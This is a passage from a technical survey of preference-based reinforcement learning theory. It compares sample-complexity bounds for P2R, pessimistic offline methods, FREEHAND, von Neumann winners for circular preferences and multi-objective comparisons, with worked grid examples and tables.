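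In the tabular setting, P2R can need more comparisons than the learner takes steps. The table below shows this for a linear link of slope 1/2 on the grid with ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. With this link, the learner could also get one comparison with the reference at every step and use the rescaled answer as a reward, much as Ailon and colleagues do.

| Method | Comparisons | On the grid |
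|---|---|---|
| One answer at every step | H⁴SA/ε² | 4.1 million |
| P2R, Proposition 5 | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) | 14.7 million |
| Each pair estimated once | H²SA/(α²ε²) | 0.46 million |

The last row is a simpler method for tabular problems. P2R needs very accurate estimates because it infers some rewards from others, which is unnecessary in the tabular case. The learner can instead estimate each state-action pair's reward to within ε/(4H) on the first visit and store the result. This reduces the number of comparisons in Proposition 5 by a factor of SA.

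The slope constant α in Proposition 5 is also smaller than necessary. It covers reward differences of up to H, but the immediate rewards of two pairs differ by at most 1. For a logistic link at temperature 1 with H = 6, using the smaller range raises α from 0.0025 to 0.197, which lowers 1/α² from about 164,000 to 26.

Comparisons of whole trajectories do need the wider range, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that α can then shrink exponentially with H. They conjecture that the slope near the relevant differences is what matters. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives some support for this, because its algorithm avoids an exponential dependence on the size of the rewards when a language model learns from comparisons of its responses.

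### Known links and repeated answers

The guarantee also depends on knowing the link function. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption is common in bandit research, and that without it the best policy can be impossible to identify (their Lemma 2). This explains why they need the assumption, but doesn't show that anyone knows the link function for real people.

If the link is logistic but the learner has the wrong temperature, the mistake is harmless, because it multiplies all rewards by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of policies. A mistake about the link's shape can be more serious. Suppose people follow a logistic link at temperature 0.2, except that they answer 5% of questions at random, and the learner doesn't know about the random answers. Compared with a reference worth 0, a reward of 0.5 wins 90.3% of the time and a reward of 1 wins 96.9%. Step 5 converts these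 win rates into rewards of 0.45 and 0.69. A move that earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0 now appears to be worth 0.41, so the learner prefers a move that always earns 0.5, which appears to be worth 0.45. This choice loses a sixth of the achievable value, and asking more questions doesn't help.

Step 4 also requires the m answers to be independent. With d = 15 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give an m of about 18 million for the grid example, even with ε₀ = 0.1. That ε₀ is far too coarse for a useful guarantee, since ε = 0.1 requires an ε₀ of about 0.002. The constants are loose, but any realistic m is still large, and a person who remembers the question will probably repeat their answer. If one person always did so, the share of wins would be 0% or 100%, and step 5 would return the most extreme reward difference it allows.

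Even weak correlation between answers limits how much repeating a comparison can reduce the error. If every pair of answers has a correlation of 1%, the standard error of a win rate near 50% never falls below five percentage points, however many answers the learner collects. For a logistic link at temperature 1, that is an error of about 0.2 in the reward, more than half of one reward on the grid.

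Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt when they extend P2R to rankings of several items. In the ranking model they use, a list with many copies of two items gives many independent comparisons between the two. They think a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently. The same objection applies to asking one person the same question m times.

Asking m different people would make independence more plausible, but it would make the link function harder to know. Like the earlier mix of careful and careless respondents, the group may not follow the logistic curve, so the learner would need the link function of the whole group, which depends on how many people answer carelessly.

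Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, P-OMLE, that doesn't repeat each question. It uses one comparison between each new trajectory and a fixed reference, and fits the reward function to all the answers together. It still requires a known link function.

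## Learning from data collected in advance

P2R can collect more human judgments whenever its estimates are too uncertain. In offline learning, the learner has only past trajectories and people's judgments of them, and can collect no more of either. In a less restrictive case, the learner gathers all its trajectories first and then chooses which questions people answer about them.

### Fitting rewards to existing answers

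When the learner can't repeat a question, it has to combine single answers about many different pairs. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which learners such as P-OMLE also use while collecting data. If the link function is known, each candidate set of rewards determines a probability for each recorded answer. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set that maximizes the product of these probabilities.

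Liu and colleagues explain that if the link function is logistic and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting the reward to comparisons is a logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features. In a tabular problem, a trajectory's features are counts of how often it uses each state-action pair.

Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and people follow a logistic link at temperature 1. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only four of C with B. A wins 622 of its comparisons, almost exactly as expected. C should win 38% of the time but happens to win three out of four. (It wins at least three about 15% of the time.)

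The estimated lead of A over B is ln(622/378), or 0.50, which is correct. The estimated lead of C over B is ln 3, or 1.10, but the true lead is −0.50. A learner that chooses the action with the highest estimate picks C, the worst action, and another million comparisons of A with B wouldn't change its choice.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this kind of failure can persist at any sample size. In their example with four actions, the policy that looks best under the maximum likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one.

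This can happen with only three actions. Suppose the dataset contains exactly one comparison of C with B, however large the dataset is. C wins that comparison 38% of the time, and when it does, the likelihood is highest with C's reward at the largest value allowed. The learner then picks C and loses 1, so its expected loss is about 0.38. If C instead appeared in a fixed share of the comparisons, the estimate of its reward would converge and the loss would disappear as the dataset grew.

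### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues use pessimism to fix the problem. The learner first finds the reward functions that are plausible given the human comparisons. It then scores each policy by its value under the least favourable of these functions and picks the policy with the highest score.

The table applies this to the three actions, treating any lead within two standard errors of the estimate as plausible.

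| Action | Comparisons with B | Estimated lead over B | Standard error | Lowest plausible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| C | 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | −1.21 |

The pessimistic learner picks A. Like P2R, it measures rewards relative to a reference option, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common option in the data, here B, as the reference.

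Learners that explore, such as EULER, instead give a bonus to actions they know little about. That makes sense when the learner can try an action and find out that it is bad, but an offline learner that picks C cannot correct its mistake.

How well pessimism works depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the policy that one wants to find. The bound of Zhu and colleagues on the loss of the pessimistic policy is, up to a constant,

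√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

Here d is the number of reward parameters and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed range, so it plays the role of α. (For pairs, the paper calculates γ from the largest possible reward, although two rewards can differ by twice as much. Its theorem on rankings split into pairs uses the larger range, which is safer.) In the last factor, which measures coverage, φ* is the optimal policy's average feature vector, v is the reference vector, and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the dataset, where x is the difference between the two options' features.

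In the three-action example, an action's coverage factor is the square root of the ratio of n to the number of times it was compared directly with B. It is 1.002 for A and 15.8 for C. Because A is the best action, the bound is almost the same as for a dataset of 1,000 comparisons that never included C.

If C had been the best action, the factor would have been 15.8 and the guarantee would have been no stronger than one from four comparisons. The learner would still have a useful guarantee relative to A, because the bound holds relative to any policy, including those that aren't optimal. A pessimistic learner therefore finds a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover well, but it can miss a better policy that the data cover poorly.

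Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this upper bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. However, their lower bound is for a specially chosen set of features and doesn't include γ, so it doesn't show that the upper bound is tight for a table or that the dependence on the slope is necessary.

To apply the upper bound to a table, we can give every state-action pair its own parameter, so that d = SA. Suppose there is one decision, and the dataset compares random pairs of actions in states drawn from the distribution that the policy will face. With one fixed action per state as the reference, the squared coverage factor is at most A − 1, which gives about

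SA²/(α²ε²)

comparisons. One factor of A comes from using a single confidence region for all the parameters. With a large dataset, a separate interval for each action's lead would need only about SA/(α²ε²), up to logarithms.

The paper bounds the rewards by the length of the parameter vector, which is also wasteful for a table. With 24 state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, this length can reach 2.4 even after centring the rewards on zero. γ must then allow for differences of up to 4.9, where the logistic slope is only 0.007. These rewards differ by at most 1, where the slope is 0.197, and using that range reduces the required number of comparisons by a factor of about 700.

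Zhu and colleagues extend the method to rankings of K options. The learner can fit the probability of each full ranking, or split the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. Both approaches work, and fitting the full ranking is more accurate with enough data, although the paper's bound for it has an extra factor of K², which they think comes from a loose analysis.

They also give a bound of the same form for comparisons of trajectories, with the features summed along each trajectory. If rewards can differ from step to step, a table of rewards has SAH parameters. The slope constant must also cover differences in total reward, as it does when P2R compares trajectories.

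### Covering whole trajectories or single steps

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach beyond linear rewards. They allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory, not only on a sum over its steps. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works as follows when the transitions are known:

1. Find the reward function with the highest likelihood.
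2. Keep every candidate reward function whose likelihood is almost as high.
3. For each policy, find the remaining reward function that gives it the smallest lead over a reference set of trajectories. Choose the policy for which this smallest lead is largest.

If the reference trajectories come from the same source as the data, the chosen policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the behaviour that produced the data. The third step is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that adds a penalty instead.

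FREEHAND finds a policy within ε of any chosen target policy using about

C² log(N/δ)/(α²ε²)

comparisons, where N measures the number of distinguishable reward functions. For linear rewards, log N is roughly the number of parameters. C is a coverage coefficient, which measures how large an error in the target policy's lead over the reference can be, relative to the typical error on pairs in the dataset.

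C² is at most the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. When rewards are visible, offline guarantees usually depend only on the same ratio for single state-action pairs, which can be far smaller.

For example, suppose a walker on the ten-by-ten grid makes every choice by tossing a coin, and the target is the staircase route that alternates right and down. The route has 17 free choices, so it appears once in about 131,000 walks. But even the least common step on the route appears in almost 10% of walks, so the ratio for single steps is only about 10. In general, Zhan and colleagues show that if the ratio for single steps is C, the ratio for trajectories can be as large as C^H.

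They also prove that good coverage of single steps isn't always enough. In the worst case, the loss stays above a fixed level no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains, even if the reward is a sum over steps.

A two-step process shows why. At each step the walker goes left or right. Half the walks in the dataset go left then right, and the other half go right then left. Each move appears in half the walks at each step, so the single-step ratio for "left then left" is only 2. If going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, both recorded routes are worth 1, and they are still worth 1 if the rewards are swapped. People's answers look the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell whether to go left twice or right twice.

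This dataset could come from two walkers with different habits. If a single walker tossed a coin to choose left or right at each step, a quarter of the walks would go left twice and a quarter right twice, and comparing these would answer the question.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that both trajectories in every comparison come independently from one policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. Zhan and colleagues allow the dataset to come from any distribution over trajectories, so it may mix different policies, as in the two-step example.

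With a single policy and rewards that add up over steps, single-step coverage is enough. The proof uses an earlier result by Yuan and colleagues. If an estimated reward function has a typical error of e for the total reward of trajectories in the data, its average error for the target policy is at most e√(HC), where C is now the largest single-step ratio. For the staircase on the ten-by-ten grid, √(HC) is about 13.5, compared with a factor of 362 from the trajectory ratio. On the four-by-four grid, both factors are 5.7, so the improvement appears only with longer routes.

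The other conditions concern the functions that the learner considers. The candidate rewards must include the true one, and the candidate value functions must be rich enough to contain the results of a step of value iteration. A table that allows every possible value meets both conditions. Under these conditions, the algorithm by Ren and Xie needs about

H⁴C/ε²

comparisons. This formula appears not to depend on S or A, but it leaves out the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, which for a table grows roughly with its number of entries. It also leaves out constants for the preference model. These constants depend on the range of total rewards, so with a logistic link at a fixed temperature they could grow quickly with H.

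Their lower bound of H⁴/ε² applies when each trajectory has a numerical score whose average is the trajectory's total reward. A rough calculation gives the same rate. Suppose there are H steps with two actions each, and one action is better by ε/H at every step, so a policy that always picks the worse action loses ε in total. If the score can fluctuate by about H, detecting a difference of ε/H takes about H² ÷ (ε/H)² = H⁴/ε² trajectories. When the reward at each step is observed, the worst-case lower bound is H³/ε².

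This lower bound doesn't automatically apply to comparisons, because with a steep link function a comparison may reveal a small difference more clearly than a score that fluctuates between 0 and H. Ren and Xie's preference bound has the same leading dependence on H and C as their bound for scores, but that doesn't prove that comparisons require H⁴/ε².

Rewards must also add up over steps. Ren and Xie prove that if a trajectory succeeds only when all H steps are right, learning from scores may take on the order of 2^H trajectories. With two actions at each step, chosen by coin toss, only one trajectory in 2^H succeeds and the rest score zero, even though each action appears half the time.

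Comparisons of single actions avoid the need to cover whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues consider people who judge each action by how well things would go if the best policy were followed afterwards. The data must cover the states that the optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there. Across the comparisons, one of the two actions must also range over all the alternatives. Plain maximum likelihood then works without pessimism, because the data cover every action. Their proof also assumes that other actions are rarely almost as good as the best one.

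When the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND has to estimate them from the same trajectories and guard against errors in those estimates too. This adds a term to the bound that depends only on how well the data cover single state-action pairs, because the learner observes every transition separately. Covering whole trajectories matters for learning the reward, since people answer questions about whole trajectories.

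### Gathering trajectories first and asking later

If the learner can still ask questions, it can easily fix the three-action problem. About 17 comparisons of C with B would reduce the standard error to 0.5, half the true gap between A and C, and would help more than another thousand comparisons of A with B.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that can ask new questions but can't collect new environment data. The learner builds a model of the environment from old trajectories, simulates new trajectories, and asks people to compare them. It is pessimistic about behaviour that the old data don't cover but optimistic when it chooses questions, so it asks about behaviour that might be best. Its guarantee still depends on how well the old trajectories cover the optimal policy.

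A learner that can also explore can create its own coverage. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) have the learner collect exploratory trajectories before asking for any human feedback, so that it knows which behaviour is possible when it chooses its questions. They assume that the transitions are unknown and that rewards are linear in known features, which includes the tabular case. Their analysis requires fewer human answers than earlier theory for this setting.

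The exploration stage has its own theory, which doesn't involve preferences. Jin and colleagues' reward-free method, which uses the same kind of artificial reward as PEPS, prepares for every possible reward function. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has a list of M possible reward functions from the start and must find an ε-optimal policy for each of them. Running a separate algorithm for each function would multiply the number of episodes by M. Their algorithm needs only about

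SAH³ log M/ε²

episodes, because the transitions are the same whatever the reward.

In each episode, the algorithm draws one reward function from the list and plays the policy that looks best for that function under an optimistic estimate. It then replays these policies to collect new data and calculates a cautious estimate for every reward function. The algorithm becomes more likely to draw the functions with the largest gaps between the two estimates.

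Chen and Zhang also prove a lower bound of SAH³ min(log M, S)/ε², which matches their result up to logarithms when log M is at most S. For longer lists, preparing for every possible reward is no harder than preparing for those on the list. They credit Ménard and colleagues with a method that does this in about S²AH³/ε² episodes.

We can combine these results with the FREEHAND bound to estimate how many episodes and answers a preference-based learner would need if it explored first. A standard result in experimental design guarantees a set of questions for which the squared coverage factor is at most d for every policy. Every policy is then covered well enough that the learner doesn't need pessimism. In the table, we leave out constants and most logarithms, and we assume the learner has explored enough to know the transitions well enough to choose the questions. The grid figures use ε = 0.1,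 logistic answers at temperature 1, and the nine numbers that route comparisons can determine.

| What the designers know | Episodes of exploration | Human answers | On the four-by-four grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is one of M listed functions | SAH³ log M/ε² | d log M/(α²ε²) | 4.4 million episodes, 110,000 answers |
| Only that the reward has d unknown parameters | S²AH³/ε² | d²/(α²ε²) | 11 million episodes, 160,000 answers |

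The first row uses M = 560, the number of ways to choose three reward cells out of 16. These counts are again far too high for such an easy problem, but they show that the number of answers doesn't depend directly on how hard the environment is to explore, and that the number of episodes doesn't depend on how noisy people's answers are.

The designers may not have a list of rewards before exploration starts. Chen and Zhang report a bound by Ridel and Cohen for a fixed class of M reward functions that the learner sees only after exploring. It has the same leading term, plus S²AH⁴ log M/ε. On the grid, this extra term is larger than the leading term unless ε is below about 0.01, and at ε = 0.1 it is almost ten times as large. Having the list in advance could therefore save many episodes, even though the rates agree as ε shrinks.

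## When no single reward explains the preferences

P2R, FREEHAND and the other methods in the last two sections assume that a hidden reward explains people's answers. Sometimes no reward can. Suppose someone compares three trajectories of a cleaning robot, which rank as follows:

| Trajectory | Speed | Thoroughness | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

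The person prefers whichever trajectory is better on two of the three criteria, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, A might beat B 80% of the time, B might beat C 60% of the time, and C might beat A 70% of the time. These preferences still form a cycle, and no single reward with an increasing link function can fit a cycle.

### A mixed choice that nothing beats

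A robot that always plays the same trajectory loses to one of the other two most of the time. It can avoid this by choosing at random, with probability 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/2 for C. Against an opponent that always plays A, its win rate is

(1/6) × 50% + (1/3) × 20% + (1/2) × 70% = 50%,

and it also wins 50% of the time against B and against C. (In a three-way circle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.)

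This mix is the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against every alternative. Such a policy always exists in a finite problem. The proof uses a game in which two players each pick a policy and try to win the comparison. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest rate to which the second player can limit the first. Both players have the same options, so this rate must be 50%.

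The duality gap measures how far a policy is from being a von Neumann winner. It is the highest win rate any policy achieves against the policy being measured, minus that policy's own lowest win rate against any policy. Always playing C has a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because B beats C 60% of the time. Playing all three with equal probability has a gap of 0.067. An ε-approximate von Neumann winner has a gap of at most ε, so no policy beats it with probability greater than 1/2 + ε/2.

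Social choice theorists had already studied this solution as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Wang and colleagues trace to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). They cite a proof by Brandl and colleagues (2016) that it is the only rule with two consistency properties. Roughly, the first is that if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, so would the combined group, and the second is that adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' chances.

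Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* and applied the idea to dueling bandits. Adding copies of a policy does not affect this winner, which they argue matters for learning because a set of policies may contain many duplicates. The set of policies on the four-by-four grid contains many.

The Borda score doesn't have this property. In the robot example, A and C tie for the highest score at 55%. Adding a copy of B raises A's score to 63% and lowers C's to 50%. Adding a copy of A instead makes C win by 60% to 53%. With the von Neumann winner, adding a copy only divides the copied option's probability between the two copies.

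Dudík and colleagues also studied how often a Condorcet winner is missing. They drew random subsets from a set of 136 methods for ranking search results and compared the methods using simulated user clicks. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. The von Neumann winner usually consisted of one or three methods, and never more than five in over a million samples.

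In their learning problem, the learner sees a context, such as a search query, before picking two actions to compare. They use Sparring with an algorithm that handles a changing opponent. Finding an ε-approximate von Neumann winner among N policies with K actions then takes on the order of K log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons. A table with S contexts and A actions has A^S policies, so the count is about SA/ε², up to logarithmic factors. But the algorithm stores a weight for every policy, which is impossible when N is large. Two other algorithms avoid this by calling a standard classification method, but their bound on comparisons is larger by a factor of K.

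### Whether people's preferences form circles

People usually cite Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence of circular preferences, but psychologists still dispute that evidence. Tversky had people make the same choices repeatedly and counted one option as preferred if they chose it at least half the time. One of his two experiments used simple monetary gambles. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications of this task supported his findings but that later research cast doubt on them. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), recent replication attempts did not find the pattern Tversky reported.

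*Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that many of the datasets are consistent with transitive preferences that vary from one moment to the next. For example, someone might rank the options A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A another third and C-A-B the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three.

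Under this explanation, transitivity can still hold as a claim about psychology, but that doesn't help a learner that fits a single reward, because the learner receives only the win rates, which still form a circle. The same win rates arise if three equal groups of people each hold one of the rankings permanently. Dudík and colleagues make this point about populations of users, and it seems a stronger reason to expect circles in pooled answers than Tversky's disputed results.

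A mix of rankings can't explain every circle of preferences. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mix of rankings, the three win rates add up to at most 200%. In the robot example, they add up to 210%.

### Playing two copies of the environment against each other

To find a von Neumann winner over many steps, Wang and colleagues turn the problem into a game between two players, each controlling a separate copy of the environment. At the end of an episode, a person compares the two trajectories, and the player with the preferred one wins. Each player sees only its own copy. If it could react to the other copy, it might learn a policy that depends on an opponent, which the original environment doesn't have. With this restriction, both players' equilibrium policies are von Neumann winners of the original problem.

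The game is easiest to solve when people compare only final states. Wang and colleagues give the example of judging a cleaning robot by the state of the kitchen when it finishes. Each player then runs an algorithm for adversarial Markov decision processes, in which the transitions stay the same but an opponent may change the rewards in every episode. The procedure repeats these steps for K rounds:

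1. Each algorithm chooses a policy and plays one episode.
2. A person compares the two final states.
3. The winning algorithm receives a reward of 1 at its last decision and the other receives 0. All earlier rewards are 0.

The output is a policy that picks one of the first algorithm's K policies at random at the start of each episode.

Theorem 12 assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each algorithm's regret is at most βK^(1−c) for some c between 0 and 1. The output is then an ε-approximate von Neumann winner with probability at least 1 − 2δ after

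K = (4β/ε)^(1/c)

rounds. The proof compares each algorithm with the best fixed policy against the same sequence of opponents. On average, each does at most β/K^c worse than that policy. Adding the two shortfalls shows that the duality gap between the two players' mixes is at most 2β/K^c. Since the game is symmetric, the gap of the first mix against itself is at most twice as large, and setting 4β/K^c equal to ε gives the formula.

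For tabular problems, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm from 2019 with a regret of about √(S²AH³K). With c = 1/2, the number of rounds is, up to logarithms,

S²AH³/ε².

Each round takes one comparison and two episodes. The total count is S times the benchmark for visible rewards, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because ε now measures a difference in win rates.

The learner can also turn the output into an ordinary policy that doesn't need a record of which of the K policies was drawn. It plays the mix for extra episodes, without asking any questions, and copies how often the mix takes each action in each state. The printed lemma gives SA/ε² extra episodes, but its proof requires about H²SA/ε².

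Comparing only final states works because each one has a fixed chance of winning against any given opponent. That chance acts as an ordinary reward, so the best reply need not depend on how the player reached its current state. When people compare whole trajectories, the chance of winning may depend on the whole combination of moves, so the best reply may have to depend on earlier moves too. The learner could store the full history as part of the state, but the last step on the ten-by-ten grid would then have 48,620 states instead of one. Comparing only final states would be useless on the grid because every route ends in the same corner.

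For whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues give a different algorithm, which keeps a set of plausible transition models and preference functions. In each round, it finds the policy that would be hardest to beat under the most favourable of these, then the opposing policy that would do best against it under the least favourable. A person compares one trajectory from each. Theorem 13 bounds the number of rounds, but both searches cover every policy that can use the full history, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the searches are computationally efficient. An earlier algorithm by Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues (2022) has the same difficulty, even for tabular problems.

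The bound in Theorem 13 also grows with the complexity of the preference functions. Without assumptions about them, each pair of routes can have its own win rate. The four-by-four grid has 190 pairs, and the ten-by-ten grid has about 1.2 billion. If a reward explains the answers, nine numbers are enough to describe all the win rates on the smaller grid, and 81 are enough on the larger one.

### High reward or hard to beat

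Suppose a hidden reward does explain the answers and the link function is strictly increasing. If transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest reward, because the best trajectory wins at least half its comparisons with any other, and a policy that sometimes produces a worse trajectory loses to the best one more than half the time.

An approximate solution also has close to the best value, but how close depends on the slope of the link. If that slope is at least α, a policy whose value is x below the best loses to the best policy by a margin of at least αx. A duality gap of ε therefore guarantees a value within ε/(2α) of the best. The rate for final-state comparisons doesn't depend on α, but getting within ε of the best value would take about S²AH³/(α²ε²) comparisons, ignoring constants.

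With random transitions, the two goals can lead to different policies. Take the earlier choice between the middle state and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best state and a 39% chance of the worst. The best state beats the middle one 70% of the time and the worst beats it 20% of the time, so the gamble wins

0.61 × 70% + 0.39 × 20% = 50.5%

of comparisons. That makes it the von Neumann winner, even though the middle state has the higher expected reward under the logistic link. The learner can find the von Neumann winner without knowing the link function, because the new goal depends only on win rates.

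The difference in reward is tiny in that example but can be large in others. In the earlier two-policy example with noiseless answers, the von Neumann winner always plays the policy worth 0.01 and loses 90% of the achievable value. For policies X, Y and Z, whose noiseless comparisons formed a circle, it plays Z 71% of the time and averages a reward of 0.265, while always playing Z would average 0.3.

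If a single reward explains the answers, aiming for a high win rate can discard information about how much better one outcome is than another. If the preferences are circular, there is no true reward to maximise, and a fitted reward depends on which questions people answered. Suppose a dataset about the cleaning robot contains comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. A fitted reward would rank A first and C last, even though people prefer C to A 70% of the time.

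Pooling answers from many people raises a similar problem. The von Neumann winner follows majorities, so if 51% of people slightly prefer one behaviour and 49% strongly prefer another, the first one wins. A fitted reward may not do better, depending on how its link function treats disagreement. The von Neumann winner therefore seems easiest to justify when many people give answers and outcomes are nearly deterministic, and hardest to justify when one consistent person judges gambles.

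### Letting people answer that neither is better

The person judging the cleaning robot had to choose even when the criteria conflicted. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allow four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable, meaning each is better in some respect. All three pairs of robot trajectories would then be incomparable, so the circle of preferences would disappear.

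Drago and colleagues' framework keeps transitivity but drops the assumption that people can always choose between two trajectories. Each trajectory has a score for each of d objectives, such as speed and safety. The designers must know d, but not how important each objective is. Drago and colleagues say that practical methods usually discard pairs that people can't decide between, although these pairs show where the objectives conflict.

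In this model, each of the four answers has a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The score for "the first is better" is half the sum of the differences between the trajectories on the d objectives, and the score for "the second is better" is the negative of that. "Equivalent" has a constant score. The score for "incomparable" is a constant plus γ times a measure of how much the differences vary between objectives. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

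The model uses how much the differences vary but not their signs, so it can indicate a conflict where there is none. If the first trajectory is ahead by 10 on one objective and by 1 on the other, it is better on both. But with γ = 1 and a constant of 0, "incomparable" scores 6.4 and "the first is better" scores only 5.5. A smaller γ prevents this error with two or three objectives, but with more than three, any γ small enough to prevent it makes the model miss some real conflicts.

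Incomparable answers also make the model harder to fit. Fitting is easiest when the negative log-likelihood is convex (shaped like a bowl), because a learner that keeps moving downhill then reaches the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that it cannot be convex for any reasonable four-answer model with two or more objectives. Suppose people call two trajectories incomparable 80% of the time when one is far ahead on speed and the other is far ahead on safety, regardless of which one is faster. Halfway between these two cases, the trajectories are equal on both objectives, so people should call them equivalent. But convexity would force the model to predict "incomparable" at least 80% of the time there too.

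The paper's sample bound assumes that the scores are linear in k known features. If the learner finds the best possible fit to N answers, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted answer probabilities (a standard measure of how much they differ) is, up to logarithms, at most of order

RΛd^(3/2)k √(log(1/δ)/N).

Here R bounds the size of the parameters, and Λ bounds the difference between two trajectories' features. With one feature per state-action pair, k = SA, so reducing the divergence to η takes about R²Λ²d³S²A² log(1/δ)/η² answers.

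A learner that gets stuck in a local optimum has a weaker guarantee because its bound has a second term, of order γRΛ√(dk) times the share of incomparable answers, which doesn't shrink as N grows. This term can make the guarantee meaningless. On the grid, with k = 24, two objectives, γ = R = Λ = 1, and 20% of answers incomparable, the term is about 1.39 before any hidden constants. Predicting all four answers with equal probability never gives a divergence above ln 4, which is also about 1.39. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues show how to find the best fit by solving many convex problems, and the number of problems grows polynomially with N when k is fixed. They leave the case of three or more objectives open.

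Even a perfect fit doesn't fully determine the objectives. The answers determine the sum of the d scores, up to the usual constant, so the learner can always find the policy with the highest total. With two objectives, the answers also determine the separate scores, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. The learner can then maximise a weighted average of the learned scores, with positive weights, to find a policy that can't be improved in one objective without doing worse in the other, although it may miss some of these policies. With three objectives, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well, and some of the policies the learner finds may be only approximately optimal in this sense. The bounds count only human answers in an existing dataset, not the environment steps the learner would need to find these policies.

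## Judging how tight a bound is

A bound on the number of human answers is tight if no algorithm can succeed with far fewer in the worst case. To check this, we compare an upper bound, which some algorithm achieves, with a lower bound, which holds for every algorithm. Published bounds use different units, and ignoring this can make the comparison wrong by a factor of H² or more.

### How to read a bound

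These steps put most tabular bounds on the same scale:

1. Check what people compare. Judging two whole trajectories, two immediate rewards or two final states are different tasks, so the counts aren't interchangeable.
2. Check whether the bound counts answers, episodes or environment steps.
3. Check the size of the total reward. If it can reach H, replace ε with Hε to convert the formula to a total of at most 1.
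4. Check how the formula counts states. If the same S states can occur at every step, replace S with S/H, so that S counts the states of all steps together.
5. Look for the slope constant. It may have another name, such as κ or C₀, or be missing because the paper treats it as fixed. Dividing all rewards by H makes the link H times as steep, so only the product αε stays the same on every scale.
6. Put numbers into every term, including the ones that the paper calls lower-order.

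The benchmark for visible rewards is SAH³/ε² episodes in its original form. Converting the reward divides this by H², and converting the states divides it by H, which leaves SA/ε² episodes, or HSA/ε² environment steps. In 2020, Xu and colleagues described this rate as largely open, with a lower bound of HSA/ε² steps and an upper bound of H³SA/ε². Later algorithms reach the lower bound, at least when no step's reward exceeds 1/H.

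Xu and colleagues called their comparison count close to optimal partly because it matched the best upper bound known at the time for learning from visible rewards, which was H²SA/ε² episodes. The best upper bound is now smaller by a factor of H², so that argument no longer works.

PPS, Xu and colleagues' algorithm for learning with a simulator, needs H² times as many steps as the best possible method with visible rewards, although they also wrote that the two take equally many. They compared its H³SA/ε² steps with a rate of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for endless problems, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, and set H = 1/(1 − γ). Chen and colleagues confirm that no algorithm can improve on that rate, but it applies when each step's reward can reach 1, so the total can reach 1/(1 − γ). Xu and colleagues assume that the total is at most 1, which lowers the rate to HSA/ε².

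### The main results on one scale

The table assumes that the total reward is at most 1, and S is the total number of states across all steps. The formulas omit constants, logarithms and slope factors. The last two columns use S = 20, A = 2, H = 5 and ε = 0.1. S and H match the random test problem in the simulations by Xu and colleagues, while A and ε are illustrative.

| Result | Answers | Steps | Answers in the example | Steps in the example |
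|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible rewards | none | HSA/ε² | 0 | 20,000 |
| Lower bounds for preferences | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| PPS, with a simulator | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| PEPS with a preset accuracy (Corollary 6) | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε | 100,000 | 500 million |
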